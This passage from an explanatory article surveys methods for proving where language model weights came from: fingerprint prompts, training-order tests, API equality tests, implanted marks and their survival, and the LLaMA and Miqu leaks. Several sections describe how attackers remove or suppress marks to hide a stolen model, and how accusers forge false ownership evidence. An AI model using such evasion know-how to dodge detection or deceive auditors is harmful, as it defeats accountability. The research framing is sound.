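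Without probabilities, the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times to see which word is more common, for a total of 30,000 requests. An operator might notice the requests, especially since the added tokens can look like gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried two filters designed to catch such prompts. The filters blocked 5% and 19% of them, and the remaining prompts worked almost as well as the full set.

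A bigger problem is that the prompts have to stay secret. Hu and colleagues found that someone who knows the prompts and word pairs can train the preferences away and escape detection completely. An accuser who publishes the whole fingerprint so that others can check it may be unable to use it again, so keeping some prompts in reserve would help.

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses more ordinary questions. One part sends prompts about safety, common sense and mathematics. A small language model trained for the purpose turns each answer into a list of numbers, which should be similar for related models. The other part asks 20 multiple-choice questions from each of 14 subjects and counts how many answers differ between the two models. It counts every difference equally, although a shared mistake is probably better evidence that the models are related than a shared correct answer.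 The final score is a weighted sum of the distance between the lists and the difference in multiple-choice answers.

Yan and colleagues collected 32 suspect models. The combined method had an AUC of at least 0.99 for each of the four models they wanted to protect. When they scored 18 derivatives one at a time, the combined method put 17 of them, including both quantized ones, closer to their source than any independent model was. The quantized ones were 8-bit copies, which lose less precision than the 4-bit copies many people run at home. When the researchers had another model reword the questions and answers, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.90 for Llama and Mistral but stayed at 1.00 for Qwen.

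One of the published results looks wrong. A Mistral model fine-tuned for code scored 0.79 on the first part, 0.10 on the second and 1.00 on the combination. If all three scores use the same comparison models, at least a tenth of those models would be closer to the source than the fine-tuned model is on both parts, so the sum of the two distances couldn't score 1.00. Either the comparison groups differed or the 0.10 is a misprint.

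### Traces of training order

A developer who recorded the order of its training data doesn't have to guess how similar unrelated models are. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. *Blackbox Model Provenance* measures how much probability Nightjar gives to each of a set of passages from Heron's training data. It subtracts the figure for an independent model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. It then checks whether passages that came later in Heron's training tend to score higher.

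Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. An independently trained model would therefore favor passages that came late in Heron's shuffle only by chance, even if it learned from the same text. This makes the p-value exact, and the method can separate the two kinds of Pythia model that next-word agreement failed to distinguish.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of passages. For a small correlation *r* and *n* passages,

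z ≈ r × √n

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give a z-score of 1, which is too weak to count as evidence. A million passages give a z-score of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training order. All but a handful had p-values below 10⁻⁸. The test failed to identify three small Pythia derivatives, which had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64, but these had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also found a probable labelling error. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, has a name that implies it was trained on data with duplicates removed. However, it matched the order of the data that still contained duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and showed no sign of matching the order of the deduplicated data.

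Unlike a similarity score, this test gives some information about which model was derived from the other. Heron's developer chose the training order at random, so a model finished earlier can't contain a trace of it. The test rejects the hypothesis that Nightjar is independent of Heron's training. It doesn't strictly prove that Nightjar contains Heron's weights, because a model distilled from Heron's answers isn't independent either.

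If the service returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities by asking for the next word after each passage. This worked for OLMo-7B, with a p-value of 0.00016, but took three million queries. The researchers estimated that a typical test would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, which is cheap for a company with a serious grievance. The company may find it harder to show its training data to an outside checker, because doing so could invite copyright claims or help competitors. The researchers suggest disclosing only the training order of a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

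Researchers have also tried to detect a model from text it had already produced, without sending it any prompts. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens. A second needed only a few hundred, but the developer had to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. In small experiments, this second version stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

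### Is a service running the model it names?

Customers have a related problem. If a company sells access to Heron, they may want to know whether Heron is really what they are getting. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where the text is the same, then calculate

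distance = average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model with the same settings, the distance between them should be close to zero. The investigator can find the p-value by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the groups and recalculating the distance. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught changes such as quantization 77% of the time.

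In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used an equality test to compare answers from 31 commercial services offering four Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven services differed significantly, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Swapping in another model can cause such a difference, but so can compression, a changed setting or fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A service can therefore fail the equality test while running a derivative of the model it names, which a test of descent should still recognize.

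Even a large difference in answers doesn't prove that the weights differ. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they also varied less from one another than they should have, so a changed sampling setting could explain the difference.

For a closed model, the developer's official service has to act as the trusted copy. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested "shadow APIs" this way. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 of them used across 187 research papers and examined three closely. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a fingerprint check and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly,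 while the models the three services sold under that name answered about 37% correctly.

The medical scores are good evidence that customers weren't getting the same performance, but weaker evidence of which model was answering. The fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, did poorly when Hu and colleagues used it to look for derivatives of Llama 3 8B, wrongly matching 8% of unrelated further-trained models and 56% of unrelated quantized ones. Its designers built it to recognise known models, so those error rates may not apply here. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof, and point out that a service could switch models after passing the test.

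### Models that give another model's name

When a model gives the wrong name for itself, that name is not a reliable guide to the origin of its weights. According to ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which compares many developers' models, the share of correct answers to "Who are you?" ranged from 81% in Korean to 91% in Simplified Chinese. One model, hy3-preview, identified itself correctly 98% of the time in Simplified Chinese and 1% of the time in French, though its weights were presumably the same in both languages.

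A correct name isn't reliable evidence either, because the operator can put any name in the system prompt. Nex-AGI could remove Rio's hidden instruction before questioning the model, but a customer of a hosted service can't.

In 2026 people argued over why Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the beginning of K3's answer and let the model continue it. K3 produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never use for themselves.

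Software uses names like these to request a particular version of Claude, so they turn up in code and in records of requests. K3 probably learned from text that contained them. The names are more informative than a bare "I am Claude", but they don't show how Moonshot got the text. The company could have queried Claude on a large scale or collected transcripts and code that other people had posted online.

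The rumor about K3 calls for the same caution as a similar one about Claude, which spread after users reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had misidentified itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen. Kilo, which makes an AI coding tool, thought the likely cause was text from Qwen in the training data. It added that some users might have bought access from resellers who were forwarding their requests to Qwen, and concluded that neither explanation proves Anthropic distilled Qwen.

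The odds formula for weight tests also applies here. Suppose 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 20% of models that only picked up Claude's answers from the web. Seeing a model do this would then multiply the odds of distillation by only three. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the second is likely to rise as more chatbot text appears online.

### Evidence of distillation

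Similar answers are even weaker evidence of distillation than of descent, because either can cause them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began with Qwen2.5-14B's weights and learned from R1. DuFFin matched it to Qwen2.5-14B, which shows ordinary descent, although Yan and colleagues say that DuFFin detected distillation.

The teacher model's developer would have better evidence of distillation in its records of who requested the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale distillation attacks" on Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name* recounts Anthropic's claim that about 24,000 accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges.

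That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The case therefore depends on what connects the accounts, such as shared payment details, network addresses, or prompts that follow one template. Anthropic would also have to link the accounts to each of the three companies separately, since evidence against one is not evidence against the other two. Anthropic holds the account records and competes with all three, so it would be better if an independent auditor could examine the records.

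Even complete access records would show only that somebody collected Claude's answers. A company might collect them to compare Claude with its own model, and never train on them. To show distillation, an investigator would need to find the answers in the training data or get testimony from someone who worked on the model. The accused companies hold that evidence. A developer that hadn't trained on Claude's answers could support its denial by letting an auditor search its training data for them.

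## Can creators mark their weights before release?

A developer can add an implanted fingerprint, or mark, to its weights before anyone else gets them, instead of relying on traces left by training. One kind of mark makes the model answer a secret prompt with a reply other models are unlikely to give. Another is a statistical pattern written into the weights.

Even without a mark, an investigator who has both sets of weights can usually show that one was derived from the other. But a mark depends on a secret that only the developer holds, and the developer can put a different mark in each recipient's copy. Marks that are checked with secret prompts also work when the model runs behind someone else's service.

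### Secret prompts and replies

To insert this kind of mark, the developer writes some prompts and replies, then fine-tunes the model until it reliably gives those replies. The developer mixes ordinary text into the training data so that the model's other behaviour changes as little as possible. To check a suspect model, the developer sends it the prompts and counts the matching replies.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use ten unusual questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash of each question, together with all the other questions and replies, gives a number from 0 to 255, which determines the reply. Because the developer doesn't choose the pairings, it is harder to invent a mark after the fact.

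They count a model as a match if it gives at least two of the ten replies. In their measurements, unmarked models gave the chosen reply to a question less than one time in 1,000. The chance that two particular questions both match is therefore about one in a million, and there are 45 ways to pick two questions out of ten:

45 × (1/1000)² = 0.000045

That is 4.5 in 100,000. A copy that gives each marked reply 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

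Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the questions are independent. If every marked reply were "Sure", a model that tends to begin with "Sure" could match all ten, and ten questions would give little more evidence than one. The hash largely prevents this, because such a model matches only the questions assigned "Sure", on average one in 256. With 1/256 in place of 1/1000, an unrelated model has about a one in 1,500 chance of two matches, which is too high for searching a large collection of models. But a real copy should match about nine of the ten, and an unrelated model's chance of nine matches is around 2 × 10⁻²¹. An accuser should therefore report the number of matches, not just that the model passed.

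### Fitting thousands of marks into one model

Early marks were easy to spot. Instructional fingerprinting, a method from 2024, trained a model to respond to a request to decrypt a random message. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), the prompt included a hint that it was a fingerprint message, and the reply also mentioned the fingerprint. Other early marks used strings of random words. These do little harm to the model, but anyone running a stolen copy can filter them out.

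In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) wanted to put many more marks in a model and make them look like ordinary text. They assume that each prompt works only once, because a developer who proves ownership with a prompt may reveal it, and others can then block it. With earlier methods that were hard to filter, a model could hold only a few hundred marks before it got noticeably worse.

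Creators can make a prompt by asking a language model for a sentence that starts with a common English word. The reply is harder to choose. If it is too likely, unrelated models will also give it. If it is absurd, training has to change the weights a lot to produce it, which damages the model.

Their solution, Perinucleus sampling, is to pick a sensible but uncommon next word. Suppose the prompt is "The harbour was quiet until the", and the original model gives "storm" a probability of 45%, "morning" 25% and "boats" 12%. These add up to 82%, which passes a cutoff of 80%, so the method skips all three. It then picks at random from the next three most likely words, say "gulls", "fog" and "bells". On average, the original model gave the chosen words a probability of 1.4%.

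During training, the researchers repeatedly averaged the model's weights with the original weights, with the original weights counting for 75%. They also mixed in text that the original model had written. This let them put 24,576 marks into Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could, with little loss in its average score on six standard tests.

They then fine-tuned a marked model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. More than 60% of 8,192 marks survived, which is far more than a developer needs. Because the method picks one of three words at random, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching each prompt, even if it finds all three words likely. For *M* prompts and *m* matches, they show that

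false positive rate ≤ e^(−2(m − M/3)² / M)

If the developer tries 100 prompts and 60 match, the limit is e^(−14.2), or about one in 1.5 million. The real chance should be much lower, since most models will give "storm" a higher probability.

Alpaca is a fairly light test, though. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that further training on French conversations reduced the success rate of scalable fingerprints to zero on all three models tested, and that of instructional fingerprints to zero on two models and 40% on the third. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they show that a fingerprint's survival depends heavily on the type of later training.

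Some researchers are still working on marks that pair a single prompt with a single reply. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) inserts these pairs by targeted editing and uses prompts that mix languages. Others have moved away from fixed replies, partly because fine-tuning, merging or a changed system prompt can weaken them, as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) notes. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise the meaning of its answers on a chosen subject according to secret templates, so the developer can check a suspect model with ordinary questions on that subject.

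### Patterns in the weights

*EmMark* (2024), a simple example of a mark in the weights, works on quantized models, whose weights are stored as whole numbers. The developer uses a secret seed to choose positions and adds 1 or −1 at each, following a secret signature. If the original weights are 12, −3, 7 and 40 and the signature is +1, −1, −1, +1, the marked weights are 13, −4, 6 and 41. To check a suspect model, the developer subtracts the original weights from the suspect's weights at those positions and compares the differences with the signature.

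If the differences in an unmarked copy were equally likely to be up or down, the chance of matching 40 signs would be 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The developer must keep the original weights private, because anyone who has them can do the same subtraction and find the marks. Reordering the weights moves the marks, so the developer may have to restore the original order before checking for them.

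Some weight patterns also show up in a model's answers. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a small amount of random noise, generated from a secret key, to the weights, then tests whether a piece of text is statistically independent of that noise. If it isn't, the text probably came from the marked model. *SEAL* (2025) puts its mark in the model's internal representations of chosen facts. An investigator can read the mark directly from the weights or, without access to them, look for a slight bias in the output probabilities.

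### A different mark for each recipient

Giving each customer a different mark makes a leak traceable, but training a separate copy for every customer would be expensive. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) avoids this with small weight changes called adapters, which the developer trains only once. In the paper's usual setup, each customer's code has 16 symbols with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. This takes 64 adapters, one for each value at each position. To mark a copy, the developer adds the 16 adapters for that customer's code to the model's attention weights.

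Each position also has a secret trigger phrase. When the prompt contains that phrase, the adapter steers the model towards a particular expert, and the choice of expert reveals the symbol. An investigator who has the copy's weights can also subtract the original model's weights from them and estimate how much of each adapter is present, much as modelDNA recovers the recipe of a merge. The estimates were above 0.9998 for adapters in the copy and about 0.0001 for the others.

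Liu and colleagues identified the right customer every time in tests with up to 10,000 customers. From text answers alone, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, using 128 requests per copy. However, the trigger phrases consist of rare punctuation or invented words, so a suspicious operator might block them.

They call the loss of quality negligible, which understates it a little. Marked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average, but one of the five, Moonlight, fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a mathematics test and from 55.8% to 49.9% on a coding test, which might well matter to a paying customer.

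### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients can compare their copies to see where the weights differ. If one has the code 0110 and the other 0011, they learn that the second and fourth positions carry marks, but they can't see the marks at the first and third positions, where their copies agree. They can then average the two sets of weights, which leaves a mixture that matches neither code.

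*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) illustrates the problem using the example of film reviewers who each receive a slightly different version of a movie. Reviewers who work together can combine scenes from their versions to hide who leaked it. Fingerprinting codes, which the mathematician Gábor Tardos and others developed, give each recipient a partly random code. Recipients who work together can use only symbols from their own codes, so the leaked code should match at least one of theirs more closely than it matches an innocent recipient's. The guarantee holds only up to a chosen group size.

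Secret prompts can work in a similar way, with each copy getting a random selection of them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assume that a group can't avoid giving a marked reply if all its members' copies have that mark. The developer then accuses the recipient whose marks match most often. By the researchers' formula, with 1,000 recipients and a 1% chance of failing to catch any member of the group, each copy needs roughly 390 marks against two colluders, 5,300 against three and 100,000 against four. The guarantee is cautious, so fewer marks may be enough in practice, but it covers even a model with 24,576 marks only against groups of up to three.

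Liu and colleagues tested larger groups that averaged their weights. The table shows the largest group tested in which they identified every member in every trial.

| Code | Adapters | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols, 4 values | 32 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 symbols, 4 values | 64 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 symbols, 4 values | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 symbols, 16 values | 192 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

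With more recipients, different groups are more likely to produce the same mixture of symbols. The method rightly makes no accusation when the evidence is ambiguous, since naming the wrong customer could do serious harm. These results require access to the leaked weights, and recipients could combine their copies in other ways. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, finds that giving each copy its own mark is not enough to catch colluders. Its marks, designed for colluders who average their copies, also mostly survived when colluders took different layers from different copies.

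Another defence is to make combined copies useless. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this by reordering and rescaling some weights differently in each copy, without changing what the copy does. For example, one copy of the small network from earlier, whose output is 17*x*, could have input weights (1, 3) and output weights (2, 5), while another has both pairs in the opposite order. Averaging the copies gives input weights (2, 2) and output weights (3.5, 3.5), so the output becomes 7*x* + 7*x* = 14*x* instead of 17*x*. In one test with two colluders, a standard measure of image error rose from 23 to 79. The protection works only if the colluders can't undo the reordering before they average the copies.

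### What marks could have settled about the LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, its first Llama model, to researchers who applied for access. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. VICE reported that Meta did not deny the leak and defended sharing its models with researchers. Two US senators later wrote that the company's checks on applicants "appear to have been minimal" (press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

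It was unclear who had leaked LLaMA. If Meta had put a different mark in each approved researcher's copy, the mark in the file on 4chan could have linked it to one of them. A mark identifying only Meta would have added almost nothing, because nobody disputed who had made the model.

It would not have shown that this researcher posted the file. A colleague might have copied it, or someone might have broken into the researcher's computer. In a similar case, Liu and colleagues quote Mistral blaming the leak of its model on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". A different mark for each customer could have identified the customer but not the employee.

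LLaMA may also have spread by more than one route. A developer called shawwn, whom The Verge interviewed about the leak, said the copy in question came directly from Facebook and not from 4chan. A mark in one file doesn't show how other copies got out. Everyone who downloaded the 4chan file would have had the same mark, so investigators couldn't have used it to tell them apart.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had accidentally included a unique identifier meant to help trace leaks. If so, Meta may have had a lead without any mark in the weights. But if the identifier was just text packaged with the model, the leaker could have deleted it or replaced it with someone else's. A mark in the weights would be harder to remove or copy.

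A mark might have helped mainly by discouraging the leak, if the researchers had known their copies were traceable. It could not have brought the weights back after they leaked.

### Removing and suppressing marks

Developers usually test whether a mark survives ordinary changes such as fine-tuning. Nasery, Contente and colleagues instead considered someone who runs a stolen model as a service and tries to avoid detection. They tested ten methods, including Chain & Hash, instructional fingerprinting and Perinucleus sampling. Two use a model's natural quirks, and the other eight implant a mark.

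Attacks could make every secret prompt fail for eight of the methods, usually while lowering the model's scores on standard tests by less than 10%. For a ninth method, they made 94% of the prompts fail. These methods have basic weaknesses. Many need an exact reply, to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability, and others use prompts that don't look like anything a person would write.

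The tenth method, a statistical watermark in answers about a chosen subject, did much better. The attack made 65% of its prompts fail, but about 35 in 100 still gave a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one in 100 by chance. That would be very strong evidence of the mark, although an operator who worked out the subject might refuse to answer questions about it.

The experiments used fairly small chat models and covered only checks made through a service. Many of the attacks controlled the service's answers and left the weights unchanged. A mark that no longer shows up in answers may therefore still be in the weights, and an investigator who obtains them, perhaps through a court, could find it.

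Some defenders have responded by spreading the mark over many ordinary answers instead of a few fixed replies. The semantically conditioned watermark does this, and it survived every change its developers tried, including rewording of the answers. Others keep part of the secret outside the model. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues use a separate encoder to scramble text and train the model to recover it. The check allows for errors in the reply, and revealing a few prompts doesn't reveal the encoder. They report success on all 12 models tested, under attacks that reduced earlier methods' success to zero. But scrambled text looks odd, and a service's operators might learn to block it.

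Liu and colleagues also report that their marks survive further training, but they tested this for only 300 steps with two examples at a time, a tiny amount compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens used to train CodeLlama. When they removed the least-used quarter of the experts, the method based on the choice of expert read only 69–77% of the symbols correctly, while reading the adapters from the weights still worked perfectly.

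None of these methods helps with a model that its developer has already released without a mark. The developer can mark the next version, but people who have the old one can keep using and copying it. Many of the models people copy today probably have no mark, judging by the documentation that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

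## How is the real creator told from a false claimant?

A match between Nightjar and Heron doesn't show which company copied the other, and Thakur and Khoury rely on metadata to determine the direction of descent. Even knowing the direction isn't enough to identify the creator, because whoever holds the older model may have stolen it.

### The Miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. According to the upload page, the model took prompts in the same format as Mistral's, and people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

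Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X on 31 January, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. Mensch blamed a customer's employee for the leak and described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face take the file down. Hugging Face's activity page for Mensch's account, *Arthur Mensch*, lists a request titled "Might consider attribution" that the account opened on the leaked model's page.

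Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2 70B. This supports one detail of Mensch's account, but Llama 2 was public, so anyone with enough computing power could have built a model from it. The test identifies Meta's contribution but not Mistral's. Linking Miqu to Mistral through the weights would require comparing it with a copy that came from Mistral.

The public evidence that Mistral created the model is therefore mainly Mensch's statement. Mistral stood to gain from claiming a model that people were praising. But Mensch also said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", so its early customers could have contradicted a false claim. It was also a little embarrassing to admit to a leak and to having built on Meta's model. The statement is good evidence, though comparing the leaked weights with a customer's copy would be better.

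### Which model came first

Release dates are often enough to show which of two related models was made from the other. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, six months before Miqu appeared, and nobody seriously suggests that Meta made Llama 2 from Miqu. Dates are less useful when one of the models was private for a long time.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for the direction in the weights themselves. Their method, MoTHer, uses kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

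kurtosis = average of (*w* − μ)⁴ / (average of (*w* − μ)²)²

Here *w* is a weight and μ is the average weight. Suppose one layer has eight weights, four equal to −1 and four equal to 1. Its kurtosis is 1. Another layer has one weight of −2, six of 0 and one of 2. The average square is still 1, but the average fourth power is 32/8 = 4, so the kurtosis is 4.

Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a model learns general abilities and falls almost steadily while it is specialised for a narrower task. If Nightjar is a specialised fine-tune of Heron, Heron should have the higher kurtosis.

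To recover a whole family tree, MoTHer measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. It adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance to any parent-to-child link that appears backwards based on kurtosis, then chooses the tree with the smallest total of distances and penalties. In tests on four collections of 105 image models, each containing five families, MoTHer recovered between 83% and 100% of the links. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. On a deeper tree with five generations, MoTHer recovered 79%.

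The method also got all but one link right among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. But the later versions were more general than the earlier ones, so the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule. MoTHer's user must specify which kind of training took place, and the parties to a dispute may disagree about that. Mistral's retraining of Llama 2 could arguably count as either kind, and the same two kurtosis values would make Miqu the child under one rule and the parent under the other.

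MoTHer also gives every model a single parent, so it can't properly describe a merge. Horwitz and colleagues found that it coped well with pruning and quantization, but they didn't test it against someone trying to reverse the apparent direction of descent. Reversing it may not be difficult, because kurtosis depends heavily on a few extreme weights.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map of all public models and the changes that connect them, with lineage inferred from the weights where documentation is missing. In a dispute, such a map could reveal other descendants of the same parent, which can help show which model the others diverged from. The map wouldn't help much if the parent was private.

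### Records that only the trainer should have

Suppose everyone agrees that Heron came first, but two companies say they trained it. Training produces much that isn't in the finished weights file, including the random starting weights, intermediate checkpoints, the order of the training data and logs of the model's progress. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* notes that someone could plant a mark in another person's model and claim the model as their own. It argues that the mark alone wouldn't be enough, because establishing ownership typically takes further evidence, such as training-data records, compute logs or electricity bills.

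A thief who has only the final weights will find it hard to fake a convincing training history. The thief could mix Heron's weights with random numbers to make a file that might pass for an earlier checkpoint at a glance, but training that file further on the supposed data probably wouldn't produce Heron.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, turns this idea into a formal check. According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, the trainer saves a series of intermediate models and the data used to get from each one to the next. A judge can repeat the steps to see whether they lead from the initial model to the final one.

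The same paper expresses doubt that this settles ownership. A proof covers one exact set of weights, so it doesn't apply to a copy that a thief has slightly changed. This seems the least serious objection, because a weight comparison can link the altered copy to the original. More seriously, the designers claimed only that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as producing an honest one, which wouldn't stop a rich thief. Other researchers then showed how to forge one with less computation. Repeating training on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the judge has to allow some error, which a forger can exploit.

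The proof also has to cover training from the initial random weights, because a company that stole Heron and fine-tuned it can provide a genuine record of the fine-tuning. Thakur and Khoury point out that proof-of-learning doesn't help with models already released without the necessary records. Where a record of the data order exists, it is more convenient, since a statistical test can check for traces of that order without repeating the training.

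### Preparing a false claim in advance

A dishonest claimant may also accuse a developer who copied nothing. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* describes how this could work when a judge decides a dispute between an accuser and a suspect.

The accuser's evidence is a set of test inputs with expected answers. Normally, the accuser's model and its copies give those answers, and independent models don't. The accuser publishes a timestamped commitment, a short code that fixes the accuser's identity, model and test set without revealing them. The judge later makes four checks:

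1. The accuser's model gives enough of the expected answers.
2. The suspect's model does too.
3. The commitment matches what the accuser has now revealed.
4. Its date is earlier than that of any commitment from the suspect.

These checks don't show how the accuser chose the inputs. A dishonest accuser can train their own model and several independent ones for the same task, then slightly alter the pixels of ordinary images until all the models get them wrong. These altered images are called adversarial examples, and models that weren't used to make them often get them wrong too. The accuser registers the images with the wrong answers. A model that a rival later trains from scratch makes many of the same mistakes, so it looks like a copy.

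The researchers surveyed 16 ownership schemes for image classifiers and attacked six. The table shows five of them in the hardest setting on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where the accuser and the innocent developer used different designs and training data. The strict threshold is the lowest score among known copies, and the middle threshold is an average over copies and independent models.

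| Scheme | Usual evidence | Innocent model's score | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | Planted wrong answers to unrelated images | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| EWE | Planted wrong answers tied to ordinary features | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Li | Planted wrong answers to ordinary-looking images | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100% |
| DAWN | Wrong answers given to some customers | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
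| Lukas | Mistakes that a model shares with its copies | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% |

The innocent model passed the middle threshold for every scheme, so it looked stolen. The sixth scheme, which looks for traces of the accuser's training data, also failed. Across all datasets and settings, false claims succeeded in all 42 cases at the middle threshold and in 35 at the strict one. The paper describes Li as the only scheme to withstand the attack at the strict threshold, but by its own figures DAWN also withstood it in the setting shown here.

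The attack also worked on Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service whose design and training data were unknown to the researchers. Rekognition gave the answer they had prepared for about 68% of the images, enough to pass even the strict thresholds. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because the task had only two possible answers. Preparing the images for each attack took under 20 minutes, excluding the time to train the helper models.

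Nightjar's creator can use an earlier timestamp to refute somebody who forges a mark for the model after its release. But an accuser who uses adversarial examples can create and register the evidence before Nightjar exists. The researchers also knew of no existing models with such timestamps, so in practice a dishonest accuser could wait for the release, query the model and build the evidence around it.

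The most promising defence is for the judge to train some independent models and try the accuser's inputs on them. If these models also look stolen, the judge can reject the claim. An accuser who can query the judge's models might design inputs that don't make them look stolen, so the judge should limit how many claims each accuser can bring. Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this lowered the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, still slightly above the middle threshold for Adi. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

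Those experiments used image classifiers, but *SELF* demonstrates a false claim against HuRef, the method for language models that lets an accuser choose the tokens. SELF's own fingerprint uses only the attention weights, so neither side can choose inputs. *SELF* also reports an attempt to disguise Llama 2 7B as a relative of Qwen2.5-7B by training it to imitate Qwen's fingerprint. The training ruined the model's ability to predict text, but its fingerprint was still about 6 units from Llama 2's and 53 from Qwen's. A distance under 24 counts as a match. The judge needs both sets of weights for this check.

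### Fingerprints with a fixed target

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in methods that compare two models' outputs directly. The accuser registers images so easy that any competent model responds to them in nearly the same way. With one method, this reduced the average distance to independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, less than the 0.108 average for real copies.

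One solution is to use evidence that reproduces a pattern chosen beforehand. The developer picks 256 bits, for example a tiny black-and-white logo, and adjusts a set of images until the model's responses to them reproduce those bits. In one version, each bit depends on the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for an adjusted image and for the original. The bit is 1 if the similarity is at least 0.92 and −1 otherwise.

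The judge counts the wrong bits in the suspect model's pattern. If an unrelated model's bits were random, about 128 of the 256 would be wrong. FIT-Print reports a match when 80 or fewer are wrong, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tries.

In the main tests, FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies, including some that had been pruned or retrained for a different task. It matched none of the 144 pairs of independent models, although those pairs reuse the same 48 models. Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser by adjusting the images to work on independent models as well, but this barely changed the error rates.

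The FIT-Print paper also reports tests on the language models GPT-2 and BERT, where at most 19% of the bits were wrong, but it gives no results for unrelated language models and no formal proof that false claims will fail. A fixed target presumably helps only if the accuser can't choose it to suit the images. Otherwise, the accuser could find a pattern that several unrelated models happen to produce and register it as the target. Calculating the pattern from a hash of the developer's name would make this much harder.

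FIT-Print also relies on a trustworthy third party to register the model, images and pattern with a date. Shao and colleagues say no such institution currently exists, and suggest that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could do this.

### Two claimants and a date

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both say they trained Heron. Birch released it on 1 June. Alder points to a code that it posted on a public notice board on 1 March:

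code = hash(name, weights, secret random number)

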